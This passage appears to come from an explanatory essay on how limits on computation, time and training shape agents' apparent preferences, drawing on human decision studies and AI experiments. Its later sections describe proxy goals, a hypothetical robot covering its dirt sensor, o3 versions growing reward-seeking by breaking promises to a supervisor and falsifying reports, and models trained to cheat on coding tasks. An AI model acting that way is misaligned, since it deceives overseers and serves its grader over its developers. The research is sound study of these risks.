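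Participants also adapted their planning to where the large gains and losses were. In one version, most locations held a gain or loss of one point, and the last location on each route held a gain of 20 or a loss of 40. People who found a small loss early on a route tended to continue to its end. Huys and colleagues' volunteers, by contrast, stopped evaluating a route after a large loss, even when this lost them money. The two results are compatible, since a one-point loss may be too small to trigger the same reflex.

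The researchers also compared models of people's individual clicks, testing each model on rounds they had not used to fit it. In seven of eight settings, the ideal strategy, with some allowance for random error, predicted clicks better than any combination of simpler rules tested. A model that looked one computation ahead generally predicted them poorly.

Participants departed from the ideal strategy in two clear ways. The ideal strategy mostly stops once one route is well ahead of the next best, but this lead had a much weaker effect on when participants stopped. Participants also preferred to explore from the start of a route, even when they could click anywhere. In a version with the same range of rewards at every location, 92% of their clicks followed on from a location they had already revealed, compared with 76% for the ideal strategy. This habit hurt their performance only slightly.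 But the revealed values stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember them, and planning may be less efficient when people do it entirely in their heads.

### Six problems on one budget

A language model that has one budget for several tasks must decide when to stop working on each. *R^3-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this, using 50 contests each in Olympiad-style mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. Every contest had three easy problems, two medium ones and a hard one, in random order. The models were not told how hard each problem was, and they earned one point per correct answer.

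In one setting, the models had no tools and a budget of output tokens. In the other, they could run code, and the budget limited how many times they did so. Wang and colleagues first measured how much each model used on contests when it had no budget, then gave it 20% or 80% of that amount. The budgets were therefore similarly tight relative to each model's normal use, even if one model normally wrote much more than another.

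They also ran each model on each problem alone, five times at each of five budget levels. From these results they calculated the score the model could have reached by dividing the contest budget in the best way. This calculation, which they call the oracle, tries all 46,656 ways of giving each of a contest's six problems one of the five levels or nothing. Among those that fit the budget, it keeps the one with the most expected correct answers.

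The main comparison covers 72 combinations of six models, three subjects, two settings and two budgets. The oracle scored higher than the model in 71 of them. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8 on mathematics with tools and a 20% budget, where both averaged 4.46 correct answers out of six. Without tools, the oracle's average lead was 1.16 correct answers per contest. For instance, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 2.34 correct answers in mathematics without tools at the 20% budget, while its oracle averaged 3.94.

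The count of 71 is weaker evidence of poor allocation than it seems, because the oracle uses hindsight about which problems the model can solve and at what budget. The model has to use some of its budget to find this out. The oracle also picks the best of several success rates, each based on only five attempts, so it will tend to pick some that were high by luck. Even a model that divided its budget very well would probably score below its oracle. The size of the larger gaps is better evidence of poor allocation than the number of gaps.

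Wang and colleagues also compared the models with an equal split of the budget. At the 80% budget without tools, the equal split scored higher for at least three of the six models. But this comparison favors the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 25 solo attempts succeeded within a sixth of the contest budget, whereas the contest score is an average over runs.

Problem order also affected accuracy, which is a simpler sign of poor allocation. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, at both budgets. At the 20% budget, the first problem took between 21% and 53% of the output that the researchers could assign to a problem, depending on the model. The order was random, so topic cannot explain the pattern, though an observer who saw only one contest might think that the model cared most about the first problem's topic.

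Prompt length doesn't seem to explain much of the gap either. When Wang and colleagues showed two of the models all six problems but asked for only one answer, accuracy averaged 1.1 percentage points lower than in solo runs.

### Why models missed problems they could solve

For the setting with tools, the table shows the most common reason each model missed problems that the oracle would have allocated budget to. Shares are of the misses with enough evidence to classify.

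| Model | At 20% of natural use | At 80% of natural use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | answer unfinished or in the wrong format (27%) | stopped after partial progress (67%) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | started too late (40%) | started too late (43%) |
| GLM-5.2 | spent the budget on other problems (42%) | stopped after partial progress (38%) |
| Hy-3 | spent the budget on other problems (95%) | stopped after partial progress (38%) |
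| GPT-5.5 | spent the budget on other problems (66%) | stopped after partial progress (55%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | spent the budget on other problems (59%) | four causes, 25% each |

Under strong pressure, most of the models ran out of budget because they had used it on other problems, while under moderate pressure they more often started a problem and gave up. The models also rarely changed strategy well. GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never substantially changed strategy in response to what they learned during a contest, and the other four did so in 39% to 63% of runs.

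The model that abandoned a half-finished problem in the contest had solved the same problem alone, on a budget that would have fitted into the contest. At least where the budget went to other problems, poor allocation is a better explanation than indifference to the answer, though indifference would be a reasonable guess from the contest alone. Stopping after partial progress is harder to interpret. The model may have misjudged how close it was to an answer, or training may have made it less likely to continue.

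Changing the allocation directly gives stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues made three models try every problem once before spending a second action on any of them. The budget stayed at 20%, and the models got no hints about answers or difficulty. In programming, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 2.60 to 4.10 correct answers per contest, GLM-5.2 from 2.02 to 2.92, and Hy-3 from 1.00 to 1.56. If the models had been indifferent to the problems they were dropping, a rule about the order of work would be unlikely to have helped this much.

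The rule did not help everywhere. Hy-3 fell from 1.22 to 0.48 in abstract reasoning, and GLM-5.2 got worse at mathematics. Wang and colleagues suggest that a first attempt is more informative in programming, because compiling and testing the code shows whether more work is likely to help. In the other subjects, a brief attempt can use up budget while giving little indication of whether to continue.

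### Whether the cost of thinking belongs to the goal

The agent that always takes A could be described in two ways. Either it wants the highest payoff and thinking reduces that payoff, or it wants a high payoff and also wants to avoid thinking. The formula for the value of a strategy fits both descriptions, because it subtracts c·N whatever the reason for the penalty.

One view is that the limits on an agent's thinking are part of its circumstances. Lieder and Griffiths treat the mind's limits as fixed constraints when they work out the best way to think. Hay and colleagues changed a Go program so that it stopped simulating when another simulation was unlikely to improve its move, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. They also changed how it chose what to simulate. With 10,000 simulations per move, the new version won 64% of its games against the original. Its objective was still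 to win, and it stopped early only because the simulations it saved could help more later in the same game. A spectator might mistake its quick moves for carelessness.

The other answer is that some agents dislike thinking itself. Felso, in a dissertation on individual differences in planning, argues that planning which looks poor may be optimal for a person who finds certain parts of it burdensome, such as looking far into the future. A model that included these individual burdens explained people's planning better than simpler models did. If someone would pay to avoid an hour of mental arithmetic, even with nothing else to do, it seems odd to leave their dislike of arithmetic out of an account of what they want. But inferring such burdens from behaviour is open to the objection that any behaviour can be made to look optimal this way.

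A reasonable test of whether a penalty on thinking is part of an agent's objective is whether the penalty remains when the saved computation has no other use. If the agent refuses to think at a penalty of 2 only because it needs the time for another task, it will think once that task is removed, and the penalty was never part of its objective. If it still refuses with nothing else to do, avoiding thought is one of the things its decision process selects for. A language model might acquire such a penalty from training that penalises long answers, and keep it when using more tokens has no downside. Even this kind of agent would take B if someone told it, without its having to think, that B was worth 8, so it would be wrong to say that it dislikes B.

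## What time pressure does to choices

A deadline can make an agent stop thinking early and act on less evidence. Its choices may then become more random, and any bias it had towards one option before looking at the evidence has more influence. The agent may also give a well-practised response before it has worked out a better one.

### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often describe quick choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model. A running total of evidence, x, starts at x₀ and changes in each short interval dt by

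dx = v·dt + σ·dW

The drift v is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the option the agent prefers. The noise σ scales the random steps dW around that average. The agent takes its preferred option if x reaches +a first, and the other option if x reaches −a first. Time pressure lowers a, so the agent decides on less evidence. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (Chen and Krajbich, 2018) cites a large body of research in which pressure narrowed the boundaries without changing the drift.

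The probability that the agent chooses its preferred option is

P = [1 − exp(−2v(a + x₀)/σ²)] / [1 − exp(−4va/σ²)]

With v = 0.5 and σ = 1, this gives:

| Starting point | a = 2 (more time) | a = 0.5 (less time) |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ = 0 | 88% | 62% |
| x₀ = −0.3 | 83% | 29% |

In the first row, time pressure only adds noise. When x₀ is zero, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + exp(−2va/σ²)), which is the Boltzmann model for two options with 2va/σ² in place of β times the difference in value. Lowering a therefore has the same effect as lowering β. The choices become more even, but an observer who saw enough of them could still tell which option the agent prefers. In exchange, the agent decides about twelve times faster on average.

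In the second row, the agent starts 0.3 towards the other option. This is 15% of the way to that option's boundary when a = 2, and 60% of the way when a = 0.5. When a falls below about 0.81, the agent chooses the other option most of the time. An observer who saw only these hurried choices would get the agent's preference backwards, although v is the same throughout.

Whether v is the preference and x₀ a bias depends on how we define preference. Chen and Krajbich define a person's preference as the option the person would choose with unlimited time, and the starting point x₀ would then have no effect. This definition is less natural for an agent that always has to hurry, since it refers to choices the agent never makes.

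### The dispute over intuitive cooperation

Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, argued roughly that people give more money away when hurried because generosity comes naturally and selfishness takes thought. Across ten studies with economic games, they found that people who decided faster were more cooperative. They suggested that cooperation is usually beneficial in daily life, so many people learn it as a default, while deliberation favours self-interest in a one-off anonymous game.

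Two of the studies used deadlines to test whether speed caused the cooperation. In one, students in groups of four each received some money and chose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally, so each dollar contributed returned 50 cents to the contributor. Some students had to decide within 10 seconds, and others had to wait at least that long. The hurried students contributed 15.31 percentage points more of their money. But this comparison excluded anyone who broke the time rules, including the roughly half of participants who failed to answer on time. With everyone included, the difference was 8.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.84 to 19.00).

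In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated this experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. Rand supplied the original materials and advised on the protocol. Across all participants, the hurried group contributed 0.37 points less than the delayed group, with a confidence interval from −2.60 to 1.86. Among only those who kept to the time rules, the hurried group contributed 10.37 points more.

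The second figure probably reflects who remained in the comparison. In the hurried group, 65.9% took too long, while only 7.5% of the delayed group answered too early, so excluding people who broke the timing rules removes most of the hurried group and little of the delayed group. Suppose a third of people naturally decide quickly and contribute 70% of their money, the rest decide slowly and contribute 55%, and the deadline affects nobody's contribution. Both groups then contribute 60% on average. Excluding the slow people from the hurried group raises its average to 70%, which creates a 10-point gap between the groups.

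Most people missed the deadline, which could make this a weak test of the original claim, and Bouwmeester and colleagues accept that counting everyone can understate an effect. But if the deadline had raised contributions by 10.37 points among the third who met it and left everyone else unchanged, the group's average would have risen by about 3.5 points, which is outside the confidence interval. The deadline also made people faster, even when they missed it. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the hurried group took between 11 and 16 seconds on average and the delayed group between 22 and 34.

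Another defence is that experienced participants have learned to distrust their first impulse in these games. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, considered this explanation for their own failures to reproduce the effect, because online participants in one survey had played a median of 10 such games. The later replication counts against it, since among the 2,000 participants with no such experience, the hurried group contributed 2.19 points less.

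The dispute continued after the replication. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) reports more cooperation under time pressure in an experiment designed to get more people to meet the deadline. By the paper's count, none of 12 earlier studies by groups unaffiliated with Rand's had found an increase.

### Why the faster choice need not be the intuitive one

The original argument also relied on how long people took when nobody hurried them. The drift-diffusion model suggests a problem with this, because stronger preferences lead to faster choices. At a = 2 and σ = 1, a decision takes 3.0 units of time on average when v = 0.5, and 1.9 when v = 1. Someone may therefore choose generously and fast simply because they strongly preferred the generous option.

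Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) showed in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* that an experimenter can make either motive look intuitive by changing the payoffs. They had 175 people play the contribution game at three rates of return, including the original rate of 0.5, and compared the faster half of the players with the slower half.

| Return to each member per unit contributed | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
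|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Selfishness looks intuitive at the lowest return and generosity at the highest. The gap in the middle row could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

Krajbich and colleagues produced a similar illusion with data on patience. In an existing experiment, 41 people had chosen between $25 now and a larger sum later, and they took about the same time to choose either option. The researchers then kept only 140 of the 216 choices, selected so that taking the money now was usually attractive. In this subset, people appeared to choose the immediate money about a tenth of a second faster, as if impatience were the intuitive response.

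Krajbich and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure might still bring out a bias towards cooperation. Response times alone can't reveal such a bias, though they can help an observer estimate how strong a preference is.

### When pressure exaggerates a preference

Chen and Krajbich looked for biases in individuals. Each of their 102 participants made 200 choices between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. In one choice, for example, the first option gave the participant 95 and the stranger 18, and the second gave them 85 and 21. The choices came in four blocks of 50. Participants had 2 seconds per choice in one block, had to wait 10 seconds before choosing in another, and could take as long as they liked in the other two.

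People who were generous when they had unlimited time became more generous under time pressure (p = 0.024), and people who were selfish became more selfish (p = 0.041). Noise alone would have moved both groups towards the middle. A starting bias can explain the result if each group starts closer to the boundary for its usual choice.

To check this, Chen and Krajbich estimated each person's starting point from the unhurried choices alone. Of the 56 people who were more selfish under pressure than after the delay, 40 started closer to the selfish boundary. Of the 46 who were more generous under pressure, 30 started closer to the generous boundary, though this second result was borderline (p = 0.054). The starting point was the only part of the model that significantly predicted how a person responded to pressure.

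Opposite shifts like these could cancel out in an average, so the null result in 21 laboratories doesn't show that time pressure has no effect on individuals. The study can't confirm the opposite shifts either, because each person made only one decision.

In the worked example, the agent's bias opposes its preference, and the preference appears to reverse under time pressure. The participants' biases mostly matched their preferences, and their choices became more extreme. Chen and Krajbich suggest that people who repeatedly make the same kind of choice save time by leaning towards it in advance.

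When the starting bias favours the preferred option, time pressure makes choices more extreme only if the bias is strong compared with the evidence. With a drift of v = 0.5 and a starting point shifted 0.3 towards the preferred option, lowering the decision threshold a from 2 to 0.5 reduces that option's share of choices from 92% to 87%. With a weaker drift of v = 0.1, the same change raises its share from 67% to 82%.

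*Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* (2020) argues for a rival explanation based on attention. Someone who only has time to read their own payoffs has no evidence about the stranger's, so the deadline changes the drift as well as the boundary. In the paper's first experiment, the share of generous choices fell from 41.1% to 36.5% under time pressure, but neither of two replications found this fall.

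*The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* (2017) describes an experiment by Lindner and Rose in which time pressure, surprisingly, made people less biased towards immediate rewards, apparently because they looked more at the amounts than at the dates. If a deadline changes which facts an agent takes in, lowering the boundary while keeping v constant can't explain its hurried choices.

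### Habits that surface before a better response is ready

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may keep pressing when it no longer wants the food. Experimenters check for this with the outcome-devaluation test. After training, they make the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness, and then watch whether the rat still presses. If it stops, the prospect of food was guiding its behaviour. If it continues, researchers usually interpret the press as a habit, triggered directly by the lever or the setting. An observer who didn't know the food had been made unattractive would think the rat still wanted it. *Hierarchical Action Control* outlines an influential theory in which lever pressing starts out goal-directed and becomes habitual as training continues.

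The test has worked less well with people. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López et al., 2026) discusses a study in which people with more training kept responding for a food they had just eaten their fill of. Three later studies failed to reproduce the effect of training. Some participants who seemed to respond out of habit may still have wanted the food, perhaps to eat later, so a person can fail the test because the original goal is still active. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore ran a version with 107 students in which one response began to lose money. Most students adjusted, however long they had trained, and habit-like responses were more common among those who had misunderstood the instructions.

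People may also pass the test because they have time to override a habit. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) took that time away. They changed which response was correct instead of devaluing an outcome.

The 22 participants practised pressing one of four keys for each of four symbols, 4,000 times over four days. The researchers then swapped the correct keys of two symbols. With no time limit, participants needed about 44 attempts to master the new rule, compared with about 40 when they had barely practised the old one, so by this measure the four days of practice had not created a habit.

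In the next stage, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared at a random moment up to 1,200 milliseconds before that tone, which controlled how long they had to prepare. With less than about 300 milliseconds, they could only guess. Between 300 and 600 milliseconds, they often pressed the old key, and with more time they mostly pressed the new one. But even with 900 to 1,200 milliseconds, they pressed the old key more often than they did after minimal practice.

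Hardwick and colleagues explain this as a race. The old response becomes ready at a time T_A, which varies from trial to trial, and the new response usually becomes ready later, at T_B, and replaces it. Apart from guesses and lapses, the probability of pressing the old key at time t is

P(old) = P(T_A < t) × P(T_B > t)

If the old response is ready in 90% of trials at a given moment and the new one in 30%, only the old response is ready in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of trials, and participants press the old key in those trials. This model explained the choices of 17 of the 22 participants better than a model without a habit did.

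Another 14 people practised for 20 days and pressed the old key even more often when hurried. The race model can explain the increase without assuming a stronger habit. Practice made the old response ready sooner, which left more time for people to make it.

The time course also helps distinguish this kind of habit from a starting bias, which has the most influence on choices made with the least evidence. In this experiment, the most hurried responses were random, and the old key was most common among slightly slower responses.

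Time pressure has a much weaker effect in the devaluation test itself. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same six days of training. They then told one group (29 people) that an outcome had lost its value, and gave the other (28 people) a new rule for which response was correct. In the new-rule group, the share of old responses fell by about 19 percentage points as preparation time rose from 0.2–0.5 seconds to 0.5–0.8 seconds.

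In the devaluation group, responses for the worthless outcome rose slightly with more time, and two people who went against the instructions accounted for much of the rise. After Rafei and colleagues adjusted for people's general tendency to withhold responses, these responses fell with more time, but much less than in the other group. Hurried people may often do nothing when unsure, which is the correct response to a worthless outcome. Neither group included people with minimal practice, so some of the apparent habits could be ordinary errors.

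### What carries over to artificial agents

The drift-diffusion formula describes any agent, with or without a brain, that adds up noisy evidence and acts when the total reaches a boundary. Suppose a program repeatedly simulates an option that succeeds 60% of the time, to decide whether it is better than an alternative that succeeds 50% of the time. The program keeps a running total of successes minus failures, takes the option if the total reaches +4, and rejects it if the total reaches −4. It makes the better choice 84% of the time. If a deadline makes it stop at +2 or −2, that falls to 69%. Starting the total at −1, as though the program had already seen one failure, lowers the 84% to 73% and the 69% to 42%.

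The lesson about dropping slow participants also applies to programs. A researcher who discards every run in which a program missed its deadline may keep mostly runs on easy problems, and then attribute to the deadline a difference caused by the problems. Researchers can also misread response times in machines, as they can in people, wherever clearer choices take fewer steps.

Many artificial agents don't fit the formula. The chess program that takes the defended pawn has no noise in its search, and a network that runs one fixed computation per move has no boundary to lower. Telling a language model in its prompt to hurry may not reduce its computation, so only experiments can show how it will respond.

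The race between old and new responses can occur in any agent that retrieves stored responses quickly and overrides them with a slower process. For example, a program might load a stored move immediately and replace it once a search finishes. If the stored move suited an earlier version of the game, interrupting the search would make the program play an outdated move. We can't tell from the mathematics whether a particular trained network contains two such processes.

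The particular biases and habits in these experiments depend on human psychology. We can't infer from whether hurried people become more generous whether a language model cooperates less when it reasons for longer. There is also no general reason to expect an artificial agent's bias to match its preference, although the two mostly matched in Chen and Krajbich's participants. An agent trained where one option was usually best, then used where another is, could start out biased toward the wrong option, and a deadline could then reverse its apparent preference.

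## How limits during training shape what an agent learns to pursue

A limit during training can affect which objective an agent learns, while a run-time limit affects how the agent pursues its objective. Training keeps the policies that earn the most reward under the limit, and these may differ from the policies that would earn the most without it.

### Goals that take little computation to pursue

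A proxy is a goal that differs from the one training rewards but usually leads to the same actions. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training often favours proxies because they save computation. Their main example is evolution, which selects for spreading genes but produced humans who care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later, and disliking pain makes that calculation unnecessary.

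Suppose an agent has 100 search steps per decision. If it pursues the rewarded goal directly, it needs 60 steps to work out which outcomes serve that goal, and with the other 40 it finds the best plan 70% of the time. An agent with a built-in proxy goal needs only 10 steps to work out which outcomes serve the proxy, and with the other 90 it finds the best plan for the proxy 90% of the time. If that plan also achieves the rewarded goal in 95% of situations, the proxy agent succeeds 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time, compared with 70% for the direct agent, so training keeps the proxy.

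With 1,000 steps, either agent would find its best plan almost every time. The direct agent would nearly always succeed and the proxy agent would succeed about 95% of the time, so training with this budget would have kept the direct agent. Giving the extra steps to the proxy agent after training only makes it better at pursuing the proxy. If it moves to an environment where the proxy and the rewarded goal conflict, the extra steps may make its results worse.

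The argument holds only if a proxy reliably correlates with the rewarded goal during training. Hubinger and colleagues expect more pressure towards proxies in complex environments, where there is more computation to save and more proxies to choose from.

The speed prior, a preference for programs that run fast, can conflict with a preference for short programs. For example, a list of every turn through one long maze is long but takes almost no time to follow, while a general procedure for searching mazes is short but slow. Penalising running time therefore favours the list, even though penalising length would favour the search procedure.

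Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to make a trained system less likely to search for plans. They also conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never contain such a search. But if training does produce a system that searches, the penalty favours one with a proxy that is quick to compute over one that models the full rewarded goal.

All of this rests on argument rather than experiments. Examples of trained agents that pursue proxies don't show that computational limits are the cause, because agents can also learn proxies from training data that fail to distinguish two goals. The cheese mazes were such data, so the network trained on them might have learned to head for the empty corner even with ten times the computation. A direct test would train identical networks on identical data with different amounts of computation per decision, then compare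 their goals.

### Wrong objectives that a limit keeps hidden

An agent with the wrong objective may also earn high reward in training only because some flaw or limit in its reasoning happens to produce the right behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call this suboptimality alignment. The same objective would lead the agent to behave badly if it could plan better.

One example is a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot mistakenly believes that vacuuming destroys dirt. If a room contains 2 kg of dirt, the robot expects vacuuming to reduce the amount of stuff in the world by 2 kg, so it vacuums, and training rewards it. In fact, the dirt moves into the dust bag and the total stays the same. Once the robot understands this, it sees no value in vacuuming and stops.

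More computation would reveal the objective only if the robot already had the relevant facts, such as that the bag gets heavier as the floor gets cleaner. If it had never observed the bag, extra computation would not correct its mistake. The robot is limited mainly by a false belief, so the example only partly illustrates a shortage of computation.

Hubinger and colleagues' other example fits better. An agent at first finds only a simple strategy that its developers would approve of, and misses a complicated one that they would not. For instance, a robot's objective might be to make its dirt sensor read zero. It can vacuum, which takes two steps to plan, or fetch tape and cover the sensor, which takes five but keeps the reading at zero for good. If the robot looks only two steps ahead, it vacuums. With enough computation to look five steps ahead, it covers the sensor, and an observer might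 think that its goal had changed.

The limit during training allowed this objective to survive. If the robot had planned five steps ahead while it was learning, it would have covered the sensor and left the floor dirty, and the low reward would have pushed training towards a different objective. To catch such cases, developers would need to train or test an agent with at least as much computation as it will have in use. Even researchers don't always do this. Because they were short of computing power, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a language model with room for about 4,000 tokens and tested it with room for 8,000.

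Extra computation does not necessarily reveal anything bad. The Sokoban networks solved more levels when they had extra steps, as expected of agents whose objective was close to the reward. A suboptimality-aligned agent would instead do worse by the developers' standard as it got better at planning. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a possibility and do not report an observed case.

### Time limits on training episodes

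Many training programs stop each attempt at a task, called an episode, after a fixed number of steps. The limit is often just meant to show the agent more varied situations, but it can change what the agent pursues long after the limit is removed. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, using a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move subtracted 1, and each episode started on a random square and lasted at most three steps.

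The agents learned by bootstrapping. To estimate the value of a square, they added the reward for the next move to the estimated value of the square it led to, multiplied by a discount factor of 0.99. The standard learning program treats a timeout as the end of the task, so it counts everything beyond it as worth zero. In three-step episodes, this happens on about a third of moves, and the value of a square that is not next to a goal becomes

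v(s) = ⅔·(−1 + 0.99·max v(s′)) + ⅓·(−1) = −1 + 0.66·max v(s′)

The corrected program still ends the episode, but includes the estimated value of the square where time ran out. The factor 0.66 then goes back to 0.99. The formulas give these values for squares on the way to the larger goal:

| Steps from the larger goal | Standard program | Corrected program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
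| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 44.6 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 43.1 |

On a square one step from the smaller goal and five steps from the larger one, taking the smaller goal is worth 19. The standard agent takes it because it values the route to the larger goal at only 6.9. The corrected agent values that route at 43.1, so it heads for the larger goal.

Removing the time limit after training would not change the standard agent's choice, because the limit has already lowered the agent's estimates. An observer would probably call the agent impatient. It behaves much like an agent that discounts rewards by a third per step, although its designers chose a discount of only 1%.

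Pardo and colleagues also trained agents that received the remaining time as an input. In one task, a car has to get past a slow queue. Waiting moves it forward half the time, and overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. With one place to go and one step left, overtaking is better. With unlimited time, waiting always succeeds eventually, while repeated overtaking succeeds only eight times in nine, assuming the car otherwise stays where it is. The agent that received the remaining time learned to adjust its risks accordingly. Agents that did not receive it settled on different fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking, depending on the random numbers used to start training, so their apparent attitudes to risk were partly accidental.

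In another task, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for moving forward. The version that could observe the time remaining learned to throw itself forward just before its 300 steps ran out. Someone who saw only that moment might think it wanted to fall. With the corrected program, a robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. So a short training limit does not have to affect the agent's behavior, provided that the learning program accounts for what would have happened after the limit. These results come from measurements, and for the grid the equations also explain the cause.

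### Penalties for long reasoning

Limits on reasoning can enter the reward directly. Aggarwal and Welleck gave a language model maths problems, each with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

r = 1[correct] − 0.0003·|n_target − n_used|

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, whether it is too long or too short. A model told to use 3,600 tokens on an easy problem therefore earns more by padding its reasoning, so this reward does not discourage length in general.

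They then trained the model further with a reward that treats the target as a maximum:

r = 1[correct] · clip(α·(n_target − n_used) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps its result between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.5 at the target length and 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter. A wrong answer receives 0. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training another reasoning model in the same sequence, with about 300 steps on exact targets and then about 100 on maximum targets.

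A model trained this way might learn to avoid long reasoning even when it would help, or it might learn to estimate the value of computation and so recognise when long reasoning is unnecessary. The reward formula gives some reason to expect the first. Suppose the maximum is 2,000 tokens, and the model is right 80% of the time when it uses all of them and 60% of the time when it uses 1,000. The longer answers earn 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 on average, and the shorter ones earn 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The model would therefore earn more reward with the shorter answers, even though it would get a quarter fewer answers right.

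The results point more towards better use of tokens than towards a strong dislike of length. Aggarwal and Welleck report that the model trained with maximum length targets used more tokens on harder problems. It was as accurate as a model trained without length instructions, whereas a strong dislike of length should have made it less accurate on hard problems. Models trained with length targets also outperformed the original models by up to 10% at the same short answer length, so some of the shortening reflects better use of each token.

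The trained models also did much better than a model whose reasoning was cut off or extended at run time to fit the budget, leading by 20 to 25 percentage points at 512 and 1,024 tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute this partly to arguments being cut off midway, which the trained models avoid by making shorter ones. Two models with the same budget can therefore behave very differently because only one was trained under it.

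Average accuracy can't rule out a mild dislike of long reasoning, because a loss on a few hard problems may barely change the average. A better test would lift the length limit and look only at problems where longer reasoning helps. If the model still stopped early, it might dislike long reasoning or just be in the habit of stopping at familiar lengths. Making the extra reasoning much more useful could help separate these explanations, since a large enough benefit should outweigh a dislike but might not change a habit.

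### Longer training

The amount of training is a budget. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that agents may learn proxies early and the rewarded goal later, if at all. To pursue the rewarded goal, an agent has to model how its actions affect the proxies and how the proxies affect that goal. The second model is of little use until the first one works, so stopping training early could leave the agent pursuing the proxies.

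Longer training might bring a model closer to what earns reward without bringing it closer to what its developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this using four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that serves its developers.

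To tell them apart, the researchers gave the model false beliefs. They trained one copy on invented memos, articles and style guides in which the grader prefers one thing while a different party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference in behaviour between the two copies shows which party the model follows. The method needs two parties in conflict because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume everyone else likes it too.

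To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models that they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most tests, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four main tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the model they started from already favoured the grader.

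For o3, they first used choices that hardly matter, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties, while their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little. But on two of the four main tests, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

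| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it read any of the documents, so the large gap comes mostly from the late version becoming more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only the 9% could easily and wrongly conclude that the model was committed to keeping promises. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

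The change in o3 was measured, but the idea that reinforcement learning caused it is a hypothesis. Later versions might have absorbed the documents better, or had more chance to recall them because they reasoned for longer. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the trend. Still, the versions all come from one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not replicate, so longer training evidently does not have the same effect on every model.

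The kind of training may matter as much as the amount. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks for reward. For one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

### More varied training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards.

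A count shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model trains for 10,000 episodes. In one in ten, it tries a trick that works only on that kind of task. In one in a thousand, it tries to work out what the grader will reward, a strategy that works on every kind of task. If all the episodes involve the same kind of task, training reinforces the trick 1,000 times and the general strategy 10 times. If the episodes are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, each needing its own trick, training reinforces each trick about once but still reinforces the general strategy 10 times.

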